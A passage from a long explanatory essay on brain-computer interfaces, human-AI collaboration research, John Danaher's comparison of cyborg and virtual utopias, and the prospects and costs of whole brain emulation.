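No company has shown that a brain implant makes a healthy person more capable than other people. The nearest cases are two scientists who experimented on themselves. In 2002 Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, had an electrode array implanted in a nerve in his arm. When it was connected to ultrasonic sensors, he could judge the distance of objects while blindfolded. This briefly gave him a new sense, but the implant was not in his brain. In 2014 the neurologist Phil Kennedy paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes into his healthy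 brain because he wanted recordings of speech for his research. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and surgeons later removed part of the equipment. Contrary Research, which publishes reports for investors, says Neuralink plans to explore voluntary enhancement after it has shown consistent safety in patients.

### Measuring the speed

Researchers often test cursor control with a grid of targets. One square lights up, the user moves the cursor there and clicks, and another square lights up. They then calculate the achieved bit rate:

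B = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − wrong) / seconds

N is the number of targets. The logarithm gives the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one target. The formula uses N − 1 because it treats one target as a delete key. It subtracts wrong selections because the user would need a correct selection to undo each mistake.

Suppose there are 257 targets and the user gets 30 right and 2 wrong in a minute. Then log₂(256) is 8, the difference between right and wrong selections is 28, and B is 8 × 28 / 60, or about 3.7 bits per second. The fastest of three volunteers in a 2017 Stanford study reached this rate. The other two reached 2.2 and 1.4, according to Popular Science.

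Arbaugh later reached 9.51 bits per second, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, a page on the fan site ElonX. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Nick passed 10 in his first week, and that able-bodied people using a mouse manage 8 to 10. On a grid of 35 by 35 squares, 10 bits per second means about one correct click every second. Neuralink has therefore enabled some paralysed people to match ordinary mouse users, which is a remarkable medical result, but they would need to be much faster to keep pace with a superintelligence.

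### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour of almost any kind runs at about 10 bits per second. This may explain why the mouse and the implant reach about the same speed.

A very good typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that a reader who has seen the start of a word can often guess the rest, so each character carries only about one bit, and the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The predictability also helps the typist, who types much more slowly when copying random letters.

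In case the fingers were the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks where people mostly take information in. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A champion who studies it for 5.5 seconds takes in roughly 12 bits per second. Memory champions who learn the order of a pack of cards reach about 18 bits per second. The senses collect roughly a billion bits per second, and the brain discards nearly all of them.

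Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk would communicate with a computer through a Neuralink implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggested that he use a telephone instead.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied that the estimate covers only slow, deliberate behaviour. Someone who catches her balance on ice is coordinating dozens of muscles many times a second, and the figure for a typist leaves out everything her body does to stay upright in her chair. This is a good objection to the claim that the brain as a whole runs at 10 bits per second. It helps Musk less, because he wants a faster way to express thoughts and wishes, which is mostly slow, deliberate behaviour.

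Another problem is that the bit rate depends on how you count. Forty words a minute is about 3.3 characters a second. At one bit per character, Neuralink's fastest typists produce about 3 bits per second. But if you treat each character as a choice from a grid with 26 letters, a space and a delete key, the formula for achieved bit rate gives nearly 16 for the same typing. A grid score can therefore be compared only roughly with Zheng and Meister's figure, and a twofold or threefold difference between them means little.

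### The cable or the brain

So far, the evidence suggests that more electrodes do not bring more speed, although they should if the cable is the limit. Arbaugh set his record of 9.51 bits per second with only 15% of his electrodes active. Paradromics, a Texan competitor of Neuralink, notes that Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes have given about the same bit rate as academic systems with 256 or fewer. Paradromics has an interest in saying so, but Neuralink's own figures support the claim.

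In *Think Fast*, Paradromics claims a far higher speed for its own device, more than 200 bits per second on a test the company designed. Researchers played sequences of tones to sheep and used recordings from the auditory cortex to identify the tones. The result shows that an implant can get a lot of information out of a brain, but the information was about sounds the researchers had chosen, and the sheep didn't have to decide anything. A person with an implant that can transmit 200 bits per second might still come up with only 10 bits per second to send.

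This doesn't settle the matter, because moving one cursor is a narrow task that may keep the data rate low whatever the brain can do. A user might learn to control several things at once, as an organist does with hands and feet. An interface might also pick up a mental image that would take an hour to describe in words, letting a designer show a machine what she had in mind. In 2024 Musk expected users to exceed the existing record "by orders of magnitude" within years. Two years later, the best figure Neuralink has published is a little over 10 bits per second. If any user reaches 100 on a task that requires choices, Zheng and Meister will have been wrong about the limit that matters for brain interfaces.

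Engineers can also get more out of a slow link by having software guess what the user means. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI expects interfaces to benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. Speech implants already use language models to choose the most likely sentence when the neural signal is unclear. This usually works well, but it works less well when someone wants to say something unlikely. As the guesses improve, a growing share of the message will come from the machine.

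A person's control over a machine depends much more on who has the final say than on how fast she can communicate with it, so speed may also be the wrong thing to worry about. When the town council in the first section voted against the machine's reservoir, its decision was a single bit, which saved the orchard because the machine complied. If the machine had been free to ignore the council, a million bits a second would not have helped.

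### Whether a person adds anything

Musk's plan also assumes that a person and an AI together will do better than the AI alone. If they don't, employers and armies will be tempted to leave the person out. Researchers have tested that assumption many times with screens and keyboards, but not with implants.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The combination did worse than the better of the two on tasks that involved making a decision, such as spotting fake reviews, and did better on tasks that involved creating something. It tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person alone was better than the AI, but adding the person tended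 to make the result worse when the AI was better.

Later experiments with chatbots have had mixed results. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors difficult questions about how to manage patients. Doctors who could use OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with ordinary reference tools. Their scores did not differ reliably from those of GPT-4 alone, so the study found no evidence that adding a doctor improved on the model's answers.

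Ordinary people did much worse in an experiment that Andrew Bean and colleagues published in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Chatbots given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Users left out important details and often failed to pick the right answer from the chatbots' suggestions.

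Nikolas Zöller and colleagues (2025) found more encouraging evidence for human contributions. They used a statistical rule to combine diagnoses from doctors and several language models in more than 2,000 medical cases. The mixed groups did better than either the doctors alone or the models alone, largely because people and models made different mistakes. However, the doctors and models never interacted, so a faster link between them would not have changed the results.

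All of these experiments used models much weaker than today's best. If Vaccaro and colleagues' pattern holds, people will add less to accuracy as the models get better. A brain interface might have helped Bean's users describe their symptoms fully, but more bandwidth would have done little for someone who had the right answer on the screen and, through poor judgement, chose another.

### What patients regain and what everyone else might gain

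Brad Smith, who has ALS, used to communicate through an eye-tracking computer that worked best in dark rooms, so he could hardly talk to anyone outdoors. ALS News Today's *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice* quotes him: "I was basically Batman. I was stuck in a dark room." With the implant he can talk in places where he couldn't before. Arbaugh, who told Vance that he only took in resources and gave nothing back, has returned to studying. In Sen's terms these are large gains in capability, because they add to what the men can do. The Debrief's *Neuralink's First Human Trials Mark One Year of Control Through Telepathy* reports that the first three users chose to use the implant for an average of 6.5 hours a day.

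Smith's implant gave him a way to interact with the world that most people already have through their hands and voices. Someone who can use a mouse would undergo brain surgery and, at present, gain only another way to do what a mouse does. The companies nevertheless talk as if everybody will get the same benefit. OpenAI describes Merge's mission as maximising "human ability, agency, and experience", and Sumner Norman, one of Merge's founders, says that restoration and augmentation lie on a continuum, which may well be true of the hardware but isn't true of the benefit.

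The people who build and fund these devices seem to feel the same way. Will Biederman, who designed a chip that Neuralink licensed and now runs a company that makes wearable ultrasound devices, told Infobae that nobody really wants a hole in the head. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, says Altman wouldn't have anything implanted in his head, though he would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer it.

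Patients also depend on the company after they receive the implant, as Second Sight's patients did. If Neuralink lost interest in the product, Smith might be back in the dark room. He has good reason to accept that risk because he had so little to lose. A healthy person would have much less reason to give up part of her independence for a slightly quicker search.

### Devices that write to the brain

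Kurzweil's plan and Altman's wish for an answer from ChatGPT both require an interface that can read signals from the brain and write signals to it. Neuralink's current product only reads. Its planned Blindsight implant would stimulate the visual cortex to give blind people a rough form of sight, and LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* reports that the company was waiting for regulators in January 2026. Other researchers have shown that writing to the brain can make reading from it more useful. In a 2021 experiment, a paralysed man moved objects with a robotic arm about twice as fast when electrodes in his brain gave him a sense of touch.

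More ambitious methods would use light. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes neurons that would be grown outside the body and laid on the surface of the cortex, where they would grow into the brain and a device could activate them with light. The patent doesn't show that Neuralink has built any of this. Karl Deisseroth, who shared the 2026 Nobel Prize in medicine for the underlying technique, said light-based interfaces "probably will take a little time to build", according to Inside BCI's *Nobel laureate Karl Deisseroth says light-based brain-computer interfaces will take a little* (2026).

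None of these devices could put a fact or an argument into someone's mind. Changing a person's moods and tastes is much easier, and doctors have already done it by accident. Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease and some psychiatric disorders. Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014) described a Dutchman who was treated with it for obsessive-compulsive disorder and developed a passion for the country singer Johnny Cash. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. He enjoyed Cash's music and saw nothing wrong with enjoying it, so he would have passed Frankfurt's test.

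Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported a far more serious case in 2004. A man with severe Parkinson's became manic when his stimulator was on and could not make competent decisions. When it was off, he was competent but could barely move. His doctors switched it off and asked him what he wanted, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. They could trust his answer because his mind recovered when the device was off. A brain that had spent ten years adapting to an interface might not recover in the same way.

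Most laws on neural data deal with reading data from the brain. In 2024 Colorado and California added data from the nervous system to the sensitive information that their privacy laws protect, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2025. Colorado requires companies to get consent, but only for neural data they use to identify people. California lets customers limit what companies do with the data, but its law doesn't cover conclusions that companies draw from other information, such as how long someone looks at an advertisement.

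Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that makes headsets for recording brain waves, to delete former senator Guido Girardi's data. In 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation that also covers devices that alter brain activity.

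A privacy law would stop the bridge engineer's implant company from selling a record of her reactions to a design, but it would do much less to stop the company from changing those reactions. Medical regulators would check whether an update was safe and did what the company claimed, but they have little experience checking whether updates make people easier to persuade.

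## Danaher's comparison of a cyborg utopia and a virtual utopia

John Danaher, who teaches law at the University of Galway in Ireland, doubts that people should want to keep up with machines, which Kurzweil, Musk and Altman hope will be possible. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he compares two ways of living once machines do most things better. People could become cyborgs, or they could withdraw into what he calls virtual worlds. He prefers the virtual worlds, but he uses "virtual" broadly enough to include a chess club. His argument assumes only that there are enough specialised systems to do most of what people now do, not that there is a superintelligence.

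### How automation cuts effort off from results

The book begins with the sentence "Human obsolescence is imminent", which Danaher admits in FUTURES Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?* was partly hyperbole. He means that people are becoming less useful, not that they will die out. His clearest example is farming, which occupied more than half the population of most European countries as recently as a century ago and now occupies less than 5%.

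Danaher also welcomes the decline of paid work. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) accepts that many people enjoy their jobs but argues that employment as an institution is bad and getting worse. He says that employers have arbitrary power over their staff, jobs are insecure, pay is very unequal, and work takes over people's free time and thoughts. He thinks taking a job usually makes sense for each person, but the system of employment that results is bad for most of them. He would replace wages with a basic income, a regular payment that people receive whether or not they work.

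But machines capable of ending paid work will also take over other activities. Someone who leaves an office job to do science or relieve poverty may find that machines do those things better. Danaher calls this a paradox, because the automation that frees people from work also takes away much of what they might have done with their freedom. It cuts the link between what a person does and what happens in the world. He illustrates the danger with the Pixar film *WALL-E*, in which people float around a spaceship in chairs while robots feed them, entertain them and fly the ship.

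Danaher and Nyholm, in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, later set out more exactly what people stand to lose. They argue that work is meaningful partly because people achieve things in it. The worth of an achievement depends on the value of the result, how far the person caused it, how much effort and commitment it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. They think automation weakens all of these except the last. In one of their examples, an Amazon warehouse worker collects orders along a route planned by an algorithm. The customers still get their parcels, but she no longer contributes any judgement, and her employer may reprimand her for trying a different route.

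Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that new achievements elsewhere may offset these losses, and that nobody has shown that automation destroys more opportunities than it creates. He also thinks that workers who merely follow a machine's orders have lost autonomy rather than achievement. These are good points about today's economy, but they apply less well to the future Danaher's book describes, because if machines do nearly everything valuable better than people, people will have few opportunities left for new achievements.

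Automation bears most directly on one of the first section's five questions about agency, whether a person's acts change anything that matters. Danaher says machines also distract people, manipulate and dominate them, make the world harder to understand, and turn them into "moral patients", who receive benefits but bring nothing about. Manipulation affects whether a person's choices are her own, and a population of moral patients could hardly exercise collective control. Their options might still keep growing, so someone who looked only at options would miss these harms.

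### What Danaher counts as a utopia

Danaher, as quoted in Synapse Analytics' *Automation of Labor*, defines a utopia as a "prospectively achievable scheme of radical social-political improvement" that would leave everyone affected better off. It must be reachable from the present, and life in it must be very different from life now.

Danaher wants what he calls a "horizonal" utopia, a society that is peaceful and stable but always has something new to explore. He doesn't want a blueprint like Plato's *Republic* or Thomas More's *Utopia*, where the author has settled how everyone should live.

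These criteria determine much of the ranking in advance. They require a utopia to be achievable, which counts against technology that nobody knows how to build, and to bring radical change, which counts against any plan that would keep people in their jobs.

### The case for cyborgs and the case against

Danaher used to favour the cyborg option. In a 2017 article he argued that people should race with the machines instead of against them, by developing technology that extends human abilities rather than replacing them. His reasoning went roughly like this:

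1. People get much of the meaning in their lives from discovering things, helping others and bringing about other valuable results.
2. If people stay as they are, machines will cut them off from those results.
3. People who had joined themselves to machines could go on producing them.
4. So people have good reason to become cyborgs.

The book adds an argument from exploration. Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist, has an antenna attached to his skull that turns colours into vibrations he can hear. He regards it as an organ. He has found a new way to perceive the world without trying to outdo a machine, and this is the sort of open horizon Danaher wants. Space offers another, and Danaher borrows from the astrobiologist Ian Crawford the idea that exploring it would supply people with new knowledge, art and political problems for a very long time.

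He nevertheless ranks the cyborg utopia second, for these reasons:

1. A utopia must be achievable and must break with what is bad about life now.
2. People with enhanced abilities would be employable again, and would compete over implants as they now compete over degrees.
3. The technology may come too late to help, or may never come.
4. So the cyborg utopia is an uncertain bet on something too much like the present.

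In the podcast Danaher suggests that the first cyborg workers will probably be warehouse staff in exoskeletons, who will do unpleasant and poorly paid work faster. Some people hope that enhanced workers will be able to bargain harder with their employers, but he thinks that depends on who gets the implants. He also recalls that philosophers spent a long time debating drugs that would enhance the mind, but the drugs that appeared brought only minor improvements. In a review that shares the title of Danaher's book, *Automation and Utopia*, Pitts reports that Danaher also worries that cyborgs would depend even more heavily on machines and that becoming one might disrupt humanist values.

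The philosopher Phil Torres predicts that colonies on different planets would evolve apart and, with no government over them all, attack each other out of fear. Danaher finds this fanciful because the light years between colonies should protect them from each other. He gives more weight to the astrobiologist Charles Cockell's warning that the harsh conditions in space could encourage tyranny.

### A virtual life without a headset

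Danaher thinks it is a mistake to equate a virtual utopia with a computer simulation, as most people would, because simulations contain many real things. Two people who talk through avatars have a real conversation, and a program that solved crimes would be a real detective, because solving crimes is what makes something a detective. A simulated apple, however, isn't a real apple, because it has no sugar or protein.

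Danaher thinks the historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the opposite mistake. Harari says that people already live in virtual reality, because religion and consumerism are games in which players score points. Danaher objects that believers don't think they are playing. He counts an activity as virtual, or game-like, if its stakes are trivial, its rules are arbitrary and the people doing it know this. By this definition, a chess match is virtual even when it is played in person, and holding a funeral over a video link doesn't make it virtual.

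His account of games comes from Bernard Suits, whose dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978) defines a game by three features. A game has a goal that someone could describe without knowing the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient means, so a golfer can't carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. The players accept the rules because they want to play. Suits summed up playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Danaher adds that winning must serve no higher purpose, although players can still develop real skills and make real friends.

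Suits thought that if machines met every need, only games would be left. He imagined a carpenter who keeps building houses that nobody needs, and a scientist who works out answers that computers already hold. Both would really be playing games. Danaher takes this as good news, because a world with nothing left to do but play would have ended want and suffering. Suits was less sure. Near the end of his book, the hero foresees that people would decide such lives weren't worth living and would start pretending that the carpentry and the science were necessary. Danaher's players couldn't pretend this, because they have to know that the stakes are trivial.

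Danaher's main argument for a life of games is about craft:

1. People can flourish by mastering a skill for its own sake.
2. The need to earn money or produce results distorts this.
3. Games offer plenty of skills to master without that need.
4. So people could live the life of a craftsperson best in a world of games.

Danaher draws on the sociologist Richard Sennett, who describes craftspeople as working for love of the work, and on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argues that virtues make sense only within a particular activity. On MacIntyre's view, a person can be courageous only as something specific, such as a soldier or a footballer. Danaher points out that machines already make tables and swords more efficiently than people do, so blacksmithing would already be a game if nobody did it for money.

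Danaher admits that some players would chase fame instead of money, but he points to the amateurs who turn up every week to play sports that will never make them famous. Games would not fill the whole of life either, since people would still have families, friends and neighbours who needed help.

### Nozick's framework

Because people want to play different games, Danaher turns to the last part of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick reasoned that a perfect world would be one that every member preferred to all the alternatives. People's tastes differ too much for any single society to meet this standard, so he proposed a framework in which people form communities with whatever rules they like, anyone can move from one to another, and a minimal state keeps the peace between them.

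Danaher likes the idea but thinks it would be hard to carry out on Earth, because land is limited and some communities would want to convert or conquer their neighbours. He suggests putting the communities in computer simulations, where space is not a problem and boundaries are easier to keep. This is the only part of his virtual utopia that relies heavily on computers.

### What survives on a simulated mountain

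The brother in the first section climbs a mountain in a virtual world. Suppose he has practised for four years and the software could put him on the summit at any moment. He doesn't let himself ask it to, so the climb is a game in Suits's sense. Climbing a real mountain that has a cable car to the top would also be a game in this sense.

The climb still meets most of Danaher and Nyholm's criteria for an achievement. The climber chooses to do it, spends four years on it, and succeeds through his own skill, but the result has almost no value to anyone else. A mountain rescuer who brings down an injured walker meets the same criteria and also saves the walker's life. In the future Danaher describes, a machine would reach the walker before she did.

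The brother can show only some kinds of courage. His fear is real, and he can try again after a humiliating fall, but if he can't be hurt, he can't show the courage of someone who risks her life.

Unlike a real mountain, a simulated one could also be altered during the climb. Whoever runs the simulation could make the holds slightly easier whenever the climber was about to give up. He would reach the top believing he had mastered the mountain, unaware that he had contributed less to the result. If he carved wood instead, even in a style he invented, the wood would split whenever he cut it badly. Danaher's utopia is therefore safest from manipulation when it uses no computers, but without them Danaher must again divide a limited amount of land among Nozick's communities.

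### Whether trivial goals are enough

Danaher's optimism about games relies on Thomas Hurka, a philosopher who finds value in doing something difficult even when the goal itself is worthless. Ober and Tasioulas, in *Work, Play, Reality*, disagree. They define achievement as using your powers to meet a difficult challenge for a worthwhile end. Getting a ball into a hole isn't a worthwhile end, they argue, so skill at golf can't replace what most nurses, plumbers or farmers get from their work. They say that when factory workers kick a ball about at lunchtime, the point is mainly to have fun. They also value work because it makes people deal with a reality that nobody designed, which the brother's mountain lacks.

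Both sides can explain why people in well-paid but pointless jobs are often miserable. Ober and Tasioulas say that the work has no worthwhile end. Danaher could say that people need the wage and can't stop, which is why he denies that such a job is a game. Contented amateur chess players seem to support Danaher's explanation, since chess has no worthwhile end either. But most amateurs today also have or had a job, or do something else that matters to other people, so nobody knows how they would feel about chess if it were the most important thing they did.

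Danaher has three replies to the charge that a life of games is impoverished. First, he argues that there are many human goods and no clear way to rank every mixture of them. People who pursue discoveries, for example, often neglect their families. Second, he insists that the skills and virtues people develop in games are real. His third and boldest reply is that people may have a duty to leave some activities to machines. If self-driving cars turn out to be safer, he says, it would be wrong to insist on driving yourself, and the same could be true of many other activities. On this view, the mountain rescuer should stay at home if she would only hinder the machine.

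Lucas Scripter thinks Danaher overstates how much people would lose. In *Meaningful Lives in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that machines can't take over activities whose point is to change the person who does them. For example, a machine can prove a theorem for you, but you still have to understand it yourself. This leaves people with more than games, at least until an implant can also supply the understanding.

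Scripter (2026) is less optimistic about people who lose their jobs in the process, arguing in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* that other activities can't simply replace the meaning people find in work, because that meaning is embedded in the rest of their lives. If a baker who had served the same street for thirty years had to close her shop, she would lose more than the chance to use her skills, and taking up chess would not replace the meaning she had found in her work.

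### Today's implants and tomorrow's machines

Danaher's comparison is lopsided in one respect. He judges cyborgs largely by the devices of 2019, such as exoskeletons and early brain implants, but he assumes his virtual utopia will have machines that can run the economy and make discoveries. Machines that capable might also design much better implants, as Kurzweil expects. Danaher can reply that games need no new technology, and his doubts about implants have held up so far. But the devices of 2019 or 2026 are a poor guide to what people could choose once a superintelligence existed.

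Danaher's objection that successful cyborgs would be back at work applies whatever the date, but only if enhanced people need wages. With the basic income that he gives the players in his virtual utopia, a cyborg could study biology for the love of it and still make discoveries. According to Pitts, Danaher thinks the cyborg option would threaten the basic income. This is plausible, as voters may be unwilling to support people who could earn a living. But it is a prediction about politics, and a society that managed to pay everyone to play games could presumably pay them to do science.

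Danaher has also said different things about how soon work will end. Pitts reports that the book considers a future in which only 10% to 40% of people are still employed. Danaher's undated article *AI won't steal your job, just make it meaningless* argues instead that the threat of mass unemployment has been greatly exaggerated, and that the real problem is technology taking the purpose out of the jobs people keep. His work with Nyholm has the same emphasis. If this is right, many people will still have to work but will achieve less by it, which is the worst combination on Danaher's own account. This doesn't by itself change his ranking of the two utopias, and his 2022 essay *Virtual Reality and the Meaning of Life* again defends the view that a virtual life can be meaningful.

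### Who governs while people play

Danaher's players would give up a good deal of collective control. He denies that they would abandon public life, and suggests that people freed from work would have more time for politics, as the leisured classes of Greece and Rome did. But those classes ruled the people who worked for them, whereas Danaher's players would have no such power unless they still controlled the machines. He also leaves the reduction of inequality and suffering largely to machines, and expects people to hand over more and more of the work on problems such as climate change. A political assembly that no longer dealt with any of these problems would have little left to decide.

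His argument about self-driving cars makes this problem worse. If nobody should insist on driving once machines drive better, perhaps nobody should insist on voting once machines make better laws. Danaher doesn't draw this conclusion, but it is the old argument for rule by wise guardians, which Dahl opposed. By the same reasoning, the town council in the first section was wrong to vote down the machine's reservoir for the sake of an orchard.

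People who had withdrawn would also find it hard to defend the arrangement that supports them. Ober and Tasioulas doubt that a basic income would last, because the loss of skills and status would weaken the democratic spirit it depends on. People whose work nobody needs also can't go on strike. In the cyborg utopia, employers would still need enhanced workers and would have to listen to them, which is an advantage here even though Danaher mostly counts it as a fault.

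Pitts asks how Danaher would stop the owners and operators of the simulations from exploiting the people inside, and finds no thorough answer in the book. Nozick relied on the right to leave, since a community that treats its members badly will lose them. In Danaher's version, people could leave any world but would still depend on the computers that run all the worlds. The operator would dominate them in Pettit's sense, however many worlds it offered. Danaher cites domination by employers as a reason to abolish work, yet most employees can at least look for another employer.

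Several rival operators might be a partial solution, if each had to let people move to the others and take their friends and belongings with them. Somebody would have to enforce that rule, probably a machine if people had left public business to the machines.

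## Brain emulation and whether the copy is the person

Unlike the people in Danaher's simulations, the father on the simulated mountain has no body, because he is an upload. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the steps by which a person might become software. The roadmap came out of an Oxford workshop with specialists in neuroscience, scanning and computing, and researchers still measure progress against it.

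Engineers who followed the roadmap would need a complete list of the brain's parts, a map of the connections between them, and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. They wouldn't have to understand how the brain thinks, because the thinking should follow if they got all this right, just as a program that emulates an old games console can run games its programmer has never played.

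An emulation has to reproduce what goes on inside the brain, whereas a simulation only has to produce similar behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a chatbot that has learned from someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if you asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the event or tell you it didn't.

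### From a living brain to a running program

A technician would first preserve the brain by pumping chemicals through its blood vessels to fix the tissue in place. This would kill a patient who was still alive. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation, an American charity, gave a prize to a company that had preserved a pig's whole brain. Microscope images showed that the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals, were still there. But the company worked on anaesthetised pigs. Most people die far from the necessary equipment, and their brains begin to deteriorate within minutes of the heart stopping.

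A machine would then cut the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and electron microscopes would photograph them. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so losing a few slices could sever thousands of fibres whose ends nobody could match. Electron microscopes also reveal little about molecules, such as the receptors that help determine how strongly one neuron affects the next. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can pick out synapses, and lets researchers label particular proteins. Nobody has yet used it to map every synapse in a mammalian brain.

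Next, software would trace each neuron through thousands of images. It sometimes joins a branch to the wrong cell, so people have to check its work. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a full map of a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for correcting the tracing, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. AI has since greatly reduced tracing errors, and Schons and his co-authors on the 2025 report now put the cost of checking at about the same as the cost of imaging.

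The next step, and the hardest, is to work out how each cell and synapse behaves from the way it looks. This is hard even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often went where the map did not predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that travel outside the synapses, by routes that no map of connections shows.

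Running the finished model may be easier. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips. The true number would be higher, since human neurons have more synapses and the chips would spend much of their time waiting for signals from each other. But AI companies already run data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips.

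Finally, the emulation would need a body and an environment. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that engineers could model the brain and only some parts of the body. Video games already provide convincing sights and sounds, but a brain also responds to hormones, hunger and the state of the gut. Without these signals, an emulation might feel ill or behave strangely.

### The data problem

Scanning a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres as cubes measuring 10 nanometres on each side would produce 1.2 zettabytes of data at one byte per cube, enough to fill 60 million hard drives of 20 terabytes. A million such cubes fit along one centimetre, so a cubic centimetre holds 10¹⁸ of them and the whole brain holds 1.2 × 10²¹. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, which matches two bytes per cube and a brain of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres.

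Storage is probably not the real obstacle. The best compression methods shrink images of brain tissue by up to 128 times, which would cut the number of drives needed from 60 million to under half a million. Engineers could also trace each block of tissue as they scanned it and then delete the images.

Time and cost are harder to reduce. The Wellcome Trust's plan for the mouse brain needed 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. A human brain has roughly 2,400 times the volume, so it would take the same microscopes 12,000 years, or 48,000 microscopes five years. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, but even at $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

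### What researchers have mapped

| Animal | Neurons | Connections mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system, in several individuals |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain scanned, tracing still being checked in 2025 |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain |

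Brain mapping has had its greatest success with the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult female's brain with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading it took 33 person-years, or about 19 minutes per neuron. In an early attempt in 2018, each neuron had taken more than 11 hours.

In 2025 another consortium, MICrONS, published its map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before killing the mouse, the researchers had shown it film clips and recorded the activity of tens of thousands of those neurons. Learning how a neuron's shape relates to its behaviour requires both kinds of data from one animal, and very few such datasets exist. People have checked only a small fraction of the tracing in the MICrONS map, and in the human sample they have fully checked 104 of about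 16,000 neurons.

### What the simulated animals can do

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model in 2024. They treated every neuron as the same simple device, whose voltage rises or falls with incoming signals and leaks back towards its resting level. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires. Each signal changes the voltage of the receiving neuron by

change = W × (number of synapses) × (+1 or −1)

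The map supplied the number of synapses, and predictions about each neuron's chemistry supplied the sign. The team had to choose only W, a single number for the whole brain. They set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors made a neuron that extends its feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum. The model got 91% of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming right. This is strong evidence that you can predict a lot about what a circuit does from its wiring alone. But the model leaves out the slower chemical signals that alter how whole circuits behave, and its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, unlike those in a living brain.

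In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked around, groomed itself and ate, next to an image of its flickering brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that, according to the company, the emulation has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

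Eon had connected Shiu's model to a virtual body that other researchers had built. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the two work together. When the body touches sugar, the program activates the matching sensory neurons and lets activity spread through the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads a few neurons that Eon picked by hand and translates their activity into commands such as "turn left" or "groom". The body's existing controllers carry out the movements for walking, grooming and feeding, so the brain model doesn't control the legs directly. A few simple rules, such as grooming when there is dust, would have produced much the same video.

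Eon conceded most of this in a technical post, which called the displayed visual activity "somewhat decorative". According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, who runs the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Andregg replied to critics that uploading comes in levels. If so, Shiu's model was already a partial upload two years earlier. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, wants researchers to agree on definitions and tests of success.

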